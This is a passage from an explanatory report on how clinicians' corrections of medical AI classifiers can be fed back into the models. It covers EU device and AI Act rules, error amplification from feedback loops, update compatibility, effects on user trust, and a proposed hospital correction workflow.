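The Medical Device Regulation gives no general test for when a software change is significant, but its rules on device identifiers and the guidance document MDCG 2020-3 give some indication. The rules require a new identifier when a modified algorithm changes the software's performance or its interpretation of data, but treat bug fixes and security patches as minor revisions. MDCG 2020-3, which covers devices certified under the EU's older directives, similarly treats a change of algorithm as significant, but not the correction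 of an error that poses no safety risk.

A shortcut that makes a classifier miss pneumonia or report it falsely poses a safety risk, so removing it is more than a minor bug fix. Even a small edit can affect care: setting the asthma term to zero changes a single curve but could change which patients are sent home. In practice, a maker should discuss either kind of correction with its notified body before releasing it.

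### The patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

However, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring. A classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list, so a patient whose melanoma it missed has no right to an explanation under Article 86. Annex III does include emergency patient triage, so the right could cover software that ranks patients in an emergency department.

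Even then, the explanation may not reveal a shortcut. A hospital could truthfully tell the patient that software had given her a low priority and that a nurse had agreed, without knowing that the score depended on a film marker.

Data protection law gives people a separate right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. A diagnosis is not such a decision if the doctor really makes it herself. But in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A hospital whose doctors almost always followed a classifier might therefore owe patients an explanation under this law, although the case did not concern medicine.

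### No required method and no power to edit

None of these articles prescribes heat maps, prototypes, concepts or any other method of explanation. Articles 13 and 14 come closest. Article 13 requires a maker to describe a system's ability to explain its output, but only where that ability exists. Article 14 mentions the available interpretation tools, but only as an example of what users should take into account. A classifier without heat maps could comply if its documentation and the training given to clinicians let them interpret its scores properly.

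Legal commentary supports this reading. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, concluded that the draft Act neither required explanation methods nor banned black boxes. Several of them worked for the European Commission, which had proposed the law. The final Act added the right to an explanation in Article 86, but that right concerns decisions and does not specify an explanation method either.

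The articles don't give clinicians a power to change the model either. Article 14 expressly provides for rejecting an output and stopping the system, both of which leave the model as it was, although "addressing" anomalies could arguably include correcting their cause. Other articles require the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't comply, and the device regulation imposes a similar duty on manufacturers. A radiologist's objection can therefore lead to a legally required correction if it reveals a serious enough fault, but the maker has to carry it out.

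A hospital can still investigate bias in a classifier using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful biases. The hospital must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It may not pass the sensitive data on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

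These conditions make it harder to correct a vendor's classifier. Under this permission, a hospital that found worse results for one ethnic group could not send the vendor the patient data behind its finding. It would also need to collect data again to test later versions. Data protection law may offer other grounds for sharing or keeping some of the data, but the hospital would have to establish them separately.

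### Hospitals that build or alter a classifier

EU law is clearer than US law about software that hospitals make for themselves. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation exempts devices made and used only within a health institution from most of its requirements, though not from the general ones on safety and performance. The main conditions are:

1. The hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
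2. It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
3. It justifies in writing that no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance.
4. It documents the design, performance and purpose in enough detail for the authorities to check them, and gives the authorities information about the device's use on request.
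5. It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and explains any safety or performance requirement that the device does not fully meet.
6. It reviews its experience with the device in patients and takes any corrective action needed.

The exemption does not cover production on an industrial scale, and member states can restrict it further.

This is the easiest legal route for explanation-driven correction in the EU. If radiologists discover that their hospital's own classifier relies on a film marker, the hospital can retrain and test it without going to a notified body, and the duty to take corrective action may require this. However, the ban on transfers prevents separately incorporated hospitals from sharing the model, and the hospital must show that no product on the market would be adequate. It could support that claim by testing the available products on its own patients and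 showing that a shortcut makes them unreliable.

In-house classifiers also seem to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties unless they have an Annex III use, because Article 6(1) applies only where a third-party assessment is required, and Article 5(5) removes that requirement. This follows from the wording, but it is odd, because a hospital's classifier can be as dangerous as a commercial one and its developers may have less experience of testing.

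A hospital that retrains a vendor's classifier may take on new legal obligations. Under the device regulation, anyone who modifies a marketed device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations, unless the in-house exemption applies. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider.

The Omnibus requires the original vendor to help a new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing and validation. A vendor that already knew about the film marker would therefore have to tell the hospital about it. Vendors are exempt if they have clearly ruled out changing their system into a high-risk one, but a certified classifier is normally high-risk already.

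### The dates after the Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI was published on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and took effect three days later. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now begin on 2 August 2028 for medical devices, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms, and on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

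| Date | What takes effect or falls due |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission acts that may limit duplicate duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I, including medical devices |

A classifier for emergency triage could belong to both groups. The Omnibus's explanation of the dates doesn't specify which date would then apply, so the classifier's maker should plan for the earlier one.

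The Commission could narrow the duties before they start, through the acts due in August 2027. It may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products whose own law gives equivalent or better protection, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. It could therefore limit Articles 13, 14 and 15, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

The grace period for products already on the market gives makers a reason not to correct them. Under the Omnibus, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". A significant design change ends this protection. Suppose the company launches its pneumonia classifier in 2027 and learns about the film marker in 2029. The duties still don't apply if it leaves the model alone, but if it retrains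 the model to remove the shortcut, it probably has to meet them all, including the conformity assessment.

The device regulation already requires makers to correct unsafe devices, which limits the harm. But some shortcuts lower accuracy only at certain hospitals, and a maker could argue that such shortcuts don't make its device unsafe. Systems intended for public authorities must comply with the AI Act by August 2030 even if they aren't modified, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It is unclear how many public hospitals count as public authorities for this purpose.

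### The proposed revision of the device rules

In December 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify both device regulations and take devices out of most of the AI Act. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* explains that the proposal would move the two regulations from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly. The Commission would only have to take those requirements into account when adopting detailed device rules. Parliament and the Council rejected the move in their May 2026 agreement on the Omnibus, but moved machinery to Section B.

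The revision is still going through Parliament and the Council, so the question could return. In September 2026, the TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform might still take devices out of the AI Act. The association represents German testing companies, some of which are notified bodies and earn money from assessments.

On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements in the two laws and wants the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which could partly close the gap for in-house classifiers. Some updates would no longer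 require a full new conformity assessment, which could speed up the release of corrected models, depending on which updates qualify. These proposals are not yet law. The full Parliament planned to vote in its session of 14–17 December, before negotiations with the Council.

The revision could also change the AI Act's reach without amending Annex I. The Commission's proposal would put diagnostic software in class I by default, with higher classes for listed situations. Most class I devices need no notified body, so a classifier that dropped to class I would usually no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1), and Articles 13 to 15 would no longer apply to it. Gleiss Lutz doubts that much software would drop to class I, because the wording could keep even software for "non-serious situations" in class IIa.

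## Feeding clinicians' corrections into a model in use

Once a corrected classifier is back in a hospital, it influences the records used to train its next version. A doctor who believes a false alarm may record it as a diagnosis, which the next version then learns as a correct answer. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated this effect, which they call error amplification, over two decades of hospital records.

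### How a false alarm becomes a training label

Their example is a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die within 48 hours. If it wrongly predicts that a patient is dying, her doctors may move her to palliative care, and she may die when treatment would have saved her. Her record then shows a death, so the false alarm looks like a correct prediction. Nobody can correct the label later because nobody saw what would have happened with treatment.

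The simulation turns this into a rule for the recorded label $\hat y$:

$$\hat y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y=1\\ 1 & \text{if } y=0,\ \text{the model flags the patient and } z=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the outcome the patient would have had without the model's error, and $z$ is 1 with probability $p$, the chance that a false alarm becomes a wrong label. Adam and colleagues mostly set $p$ to 1, the worst case, in which doctors accept every false alarm.

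The researchers used about 31,000 records from a Boston intensive care unit, each with 48 features. They trained the first version of the model on records from 1996 to 1998, then updated it every year until 2019, testing each version on the following year's patients.

The damage depended heavily on the false positive rate, here the share of survivors whom the model flagged. The threshold with the best initial F1 score gave a rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, did worse at first but produced better models on average after 2002. At a rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, because it was flexible enough to learn the wrong labels. Without the feedback loop, the same network outperformed logistic regression once it had enough data. Dropout and weight decay, two standard methods of limiting overfitting, slowed the network's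 decline substantially.

Frequent updates did no extra harm as long as the developers kept all the old training data. Frequent updates did more harm when each one discarded the oldest records, because wrong labels then made up a growing share of the remaining data.

### Two rounds of retraining

An invented example shows how the errors can spread. A hospital takes 500 suspicious chest X-rays a year, 100 in each of five grades of shadowing. The model estimates the risk of pneumonia for a grade by averaging the shares of X-rays recorded as pneumonia in that grade and its neighbours, much as real classifiers generalise between similar patients. It flags every X-ray in a grade whose estimate is at least 50%. Version 1 was trained on correct labels, and each later version is trained only on the previous year's records. The radiologists accept every flag and eventually find the pneumonias that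 the model misses.

| Grade | True share with pneumonia | Estimate, version 1 | Estimate, version 2 | Estimate, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faintest) | 25% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 52% |
| 3 | 35% | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| 4 | 60% | 62% | 78% | 100% |
| 5 (densest) | 90% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Version 1 flags grades 4 and 5, so after a year the records show pneumonia in all 200 patients with those grades. This raises the estimate for grade 3 from 42% to 55%, and version 2 flags that grade too. A year later, the same thing happens to grade 2.

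| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 260 patients without pneumonia | 50 | 115 | 185 |
| Accuracy against the true diagnoses | 72% | 66% | 58% |
| Accuracy against that year's records | 82% | 89% | 95% |

A hospital that checked the model against its own records would think the model was improving. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) warns that AUC is misleading when such a loop exists, and recommends watching the false positive rate. In this example, even that rate would be zero in the records, because every false alarm has been recorded as pneumonia. To check the model properly, the hospital would need some diagnoses that the model had not influenced.

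If the radiologists rejected half the false alarms in each grade, the recorded share for grade 4 would be 80% instead of 100%. The estimate for grade 3 would then be 48%, and the spread would stop. Partial human checking also helped greatly in the simulations. A model with a false positive rate of 20% deteriorated considerably less when half its false alarms were kept out of the labels than a model with a rate of 10% whose false alarms all became labels. Adam and colleagues explain that a stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas their simulated checks also removed confident ones. But those checks caught errors at random, and real clinicians may find confident errors harder to reject.

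### Remedies for wrong labels

The most effective remedy on the intensive care data was to leave every flagged patient out of the update. In the X-ray example, version 2 would be identical to version 1 if the developers did this and kept the original training data. But the model would learn nothing new about the patients it flags. The remedy would also discard clinicians' objections to false alarms, because those objections all concern flagged patients.

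Adam and colleagues also tried giving less weight to training cases that conflicted with a clean validation set. This was the second-best method, but it did worse than doing nothing when there was no feedback loop. They recommend a less demanding method, Hausman rescaling, which adjusts the predicted probabilities during training for the known false positive rate and so discourages very confident positive predictions. It worked well on the intensive care data and less well on an income dataset.

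Attempts to identify the individual wrong labels mostly failed. On a credit-risk dataset, no method did better than chance. These errors are hard to spot because each wrong label agrees with what the model already predicted.

A correct warning can also make a patient's record misleading as training data. If a model rightly warns that a patient is in danger and her doctors save her, the record shows that she survived, and the next version learns that patients like her are at low risk. The same thing happened with asthma patients in the pneumonia data, except that here the model prompts the treatment. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes how replacing a risk score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibration. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports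 that using a model to adjust care can also harm other models trained on the same hospital's data, and stresses the need to track which patients a prediction affected.

### What carries over to explanations

None of these simulations involved explanations or images, but their findings about labels still apply to explanation-driven correction, because a developer who retrains on clinicians' outlines also needs a diagnosis for each image. If those diagnoses come from reports written with the model's help, the same feedback loop can occur regardless of the outlines.

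Accepted explanations can feed the same kind of loop, though this is an inference. In MEDebiaser, which trains on accepted heat maps, $p$ would be the chance that a physician accepts a wrong one. The Jabbour trial gives reason to fear that this chance is high.

Outlines have two advantages over the intensive care labels. First, a clinician who redraws the model's map is contradicting the model, so the correction can't reinforce it. A developer could therefore train on redrawn maps and ignore accepted ones. Second, a wrong outline can be replaced years later because the X-ray still shows where the lung was, whereas nobody can find out whether the patient in palliative care would otherwise have lived.

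The new outline should come from someone who has not seen the heat map. Adam and colleagues similarly argue that, in treatment decisions, clinicians' opinions are unreliable once they have seen a prediction. They suggest recording an opinion just before and just after the prediction appears. A hospital would do this only for a random sample of patients, to avoid disrupting care. The same precaution may be needed for explanations, since seeing the model's reasons slightly changed which features clinicians considered important in Brown and colleagues' survey.

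### Updates that break users' expectations

A correction that improves the model can still lead to worse decisions. Clinicians who use a classifier for months learn when to rely on it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits users' experience of the old version. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates.

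One simple measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the earlier invented example of a film marker, the cleared version found 172 pneumonias. The corrected version found 20 fewer among patients with the marker, so it missed at least 20 of those 172, and compatibility was at most 152/172, or 88%. A radiologist at that hospital has learned that the software rarely misses pneumonia. If she keeps relying on its negative results, some of those 20 patients may go home untreated.

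Many clinical models rank patients by risk instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) adapts the idea of compatibility to these rankings and finds that standard retraining seldom achieves very high compatibility.

Bansal and colleagues propose adding a penalty for new errors to the training loss, which lets a developer trade some accuracy for compatibility. The penalty is sensible for routine updates but makes a shortcut harder to remove. In the marker example, the new errors are cases that the old version got right because of the marker, so the easiest way to avoid them is to keep using the marker. A hospital that wants the shortcut gone has to accept some incompatibility and tell its radiologists which patients it affects.

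### What giving feedback does to trust

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested whether correcting a system changes how people see it. The researchers showed 153 online workers 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes that a system had supposedly drawn around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, and 18 photographs contained errors. Some participants only judged whether each result was right. Others also corrected the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. The researchers had decided in advance whether the system's accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same.

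Participants who corrected the system trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when it was visibly improving. The researchers suspect that fixing an error makes it more memorable than a correct result, which needs no action.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, gives a less negative picture of corrected explanations. The group repeated the face task with 107 people, reusing some of the original data. The abstract reports that trust fell, but the experiment's test of trust found no significant difference. People who corrected boxes did have a more negative view of how the system had changed. Whether they believed it was learning from them made no difference.

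In two further experiments, 144 online workers and 94 computing students checked a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants also corrected its explanation, a list of the five words that had most influenced the result. Correcting the words did not affect trust or perceived accuracy. But participants in every group came to believe the program was getting more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

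For a hospital, this false impression of progress may be more dangerous than lost trust. The ear specialists who used MEDebiaser were also more positive about its progress than the engineers, who were watching the performance figures. A small loss of trust might even protect patients when automation bias is the main risk, but it would do harm if clinicians stopped using a good model or stopped reporting its faults. None of these participants was making medical decisions, and the 2020 study required feedback on every image, whereas a busy radiologist would object only occasionally.

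### Patients whom the correctors rarely see

A correction can improve a model's overall accuracy while making it worse for a small group. Suppose specialists who treat adults mark the growing ends of bones as irrelevant on X-rays. Among 1,000 patients, the retrained model gets 19 more of the 950 adults right and 10 fewer of the 50 children. Overall accuracy rises by 0.9 percentage points, while accuracy for children falls by 20 points. The specialists would probably not notice, because they rarely see children's X-rays.

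In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), researchers retrained a classifier of everyday images 90 times as its training set grew from 50,000 images to 500,000, with the model labelling some of the new images. The classifier began with a bias towards the label "dog". Accuracy rose by 2.4% when the model supplied half of the new labels and by 1.6% when it supplied 80% of them, but the bias grew in both cases. The study shows that rising accuracy can hide a growing bias, but because the wrong labels came from a model, it does not show how often clinicians' mistakes would cause such a bias.

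Clinicians' corrections can also conflict. If one surgeon rejects a prototype that marks the hip joint and another endorses it as a sign of bone loss, averaging their answers partly suppresses the feature, which is wrong whether the feature is useful or misleading. Such a disagreement calls for testing the feature before retraining the model. There appears to be little or no clinical evidence on how often these conflicts occur or what harm they do.

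### A workflow for corrections

The workflow below combines published proposals with the lessons of the earlier studies. Nobody appears to have tested all of it together.

| Step | Who does it | Time reported in studies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flag during care | Treating clinician | None | Proposal |
| 2. Review later | At least two specialists, a third for disagreements, and an engineer | 12 to 23 seconds per mark | Common for research labels, a proposal for explanations |
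| 3. Retrain away from care | Developer | 2 to 52 minutes in one X-ray study | Established practice |
| 4. Test | Staff who did not make the corrections | None | Established for held-back data, rare for suspected shortcuts |
| 5. Run silently beside the old version | Hospital data team and developer | None | Common before first use, a proposal for corrected versions |
| 6. Release with notice | Developer and hospital | None | Partly established through device labelling |
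| 7. Monitor and roll back | Hospital and developer | None | Recommended, but practice varies |

**Flagging.** The clinician rejects the output if necessary, marks the explanation as doubtful and carries on with the patient. This takes her little time and leaves the model unchanged, so one hasty mistake can't affect the next patient. Pan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, proposes that hospitals log every override together with the patient's later outcome, and that they return to usual care if the software fails. *From image to insight*, a review of heart ultrasound, also calls for workflows that collect structured expert feedback. The log should also record which version the clinician saw, so that developers can find the labels it may have influenced. Since clinicians seldom question correct predictions, staff should add a random sample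 of unflagged cases.

**Review.** Two specialists look at each case separately, without the heat map at first, and a third settles disagreements, as in the breast ultrasound study by Lai and colleagues. This protects against one reviewer making a mistake or accepting an error. At the ear specialists' speed of 21 to 23 seconds per label, two reviewers would need 70 to 77 minutes in total to mark 100 cases, plus time for discussion. At least one reviewer should have experience with patients the others rarely treat. The engineer checks whether the objections point to a single shortcut that staff could label instead.

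The developer retrains a copy of the model, keeps the original training data, and excludes diagnoses that the old version may have influenced unless a reviewer has confirmed them independently. This makes the new version less likely to learn and amplify the old version's errors.

The tests described for chest X-rays show whether the model has stopped using the shortcut and whether it performs worse for any group of patients. The people who made the corrections don't judge the result, which helps guard against a false impression of progress. The law sometimes requires further approval before release.

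A silent trial runs the new version on current patients but shows clinicians only the old version's output. This produces a list of patients on whom the versions disagree, which shows where users' expectations will fail. Adam and colleagues point out that silent trials can't reveal error amplification, since hidden predictions don't influence anyone. The comparison is also biased toward the old version, because clinicians write their diagnoses after seeing its output and the records will tend to agree with it. Specialists who have seen neither output should therefore review the disagreements.

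A useful notice of a model update would tell radiologists which kinds of patients now get different results, for example, "This version relies less on film markers and will miss some pneumonias that the previous version found." This deals with compatibility directly. The notice should also tell the clinicians who reported the fault what happened to their reports, since earlier research cited by Honeycutt and colleagues found that people become frustrated when their feedback has no visible effect.

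**Monitoring and rollback.** *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) treats monitoring and updating models as a continuing part of hospital quality improvement. For a random sample of patients, clinicians should record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, so that the hospital has some labels the model didn't influence. If performance falls after an update, the hospital returns to the old version. This brings back the shortcut, so radiologists must also be told about the rollback.

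The studies did not measure how long clinicians spend flagging cases or how long a correction takes to reach them, and these two times will largely determine whether the workflow is practical.

### Evidence from hospitals

There seems to be no published prospective study or live deployment in which clinicians' corrections of explanations changed a diagnostic model that was then used on patients again. Hospitals and companies may have done this without publishing it, but recent reviews suggest the practice is at least uncommon. *From black-box prediction to transparent insight*, on liver cancer research, notes that most explainable systems provide information in one direction and offer experts little interaction. *Machine learning-driven cancer diagnostics with improved robustness and interpretability* says the best way for clinicians and models to interact remains unclear, and calls for prospective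 studies of whether explanations improve diagnosis.

*The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* (Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid, 2020) is a roadmap for "mutual explanations", a step-by-step dialogue in which the system explains its diagnosis and the physician contributes her own knowledge to the model. It does not report a deployment.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) provides the closest evidence on retraining. It examined a model retrained after it entered clinical practice. Colacci suggests that removing outcomes the model may have influenced could reduce contamination of the new training data. This supports the advice from the simulations, but the study concerns recorded outcomes, and clinicians did not correct the labels or the explanations.

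Two cases from earlier sections each show one part of this process. The update to Fibresolve, the lung-scan software, changed an authorised diagnostic model, but not in response to clinicians' objections. The Dutch interface for PIP-Net collected clinicians' objections, but its developers have not reported whether those objections improved the model.
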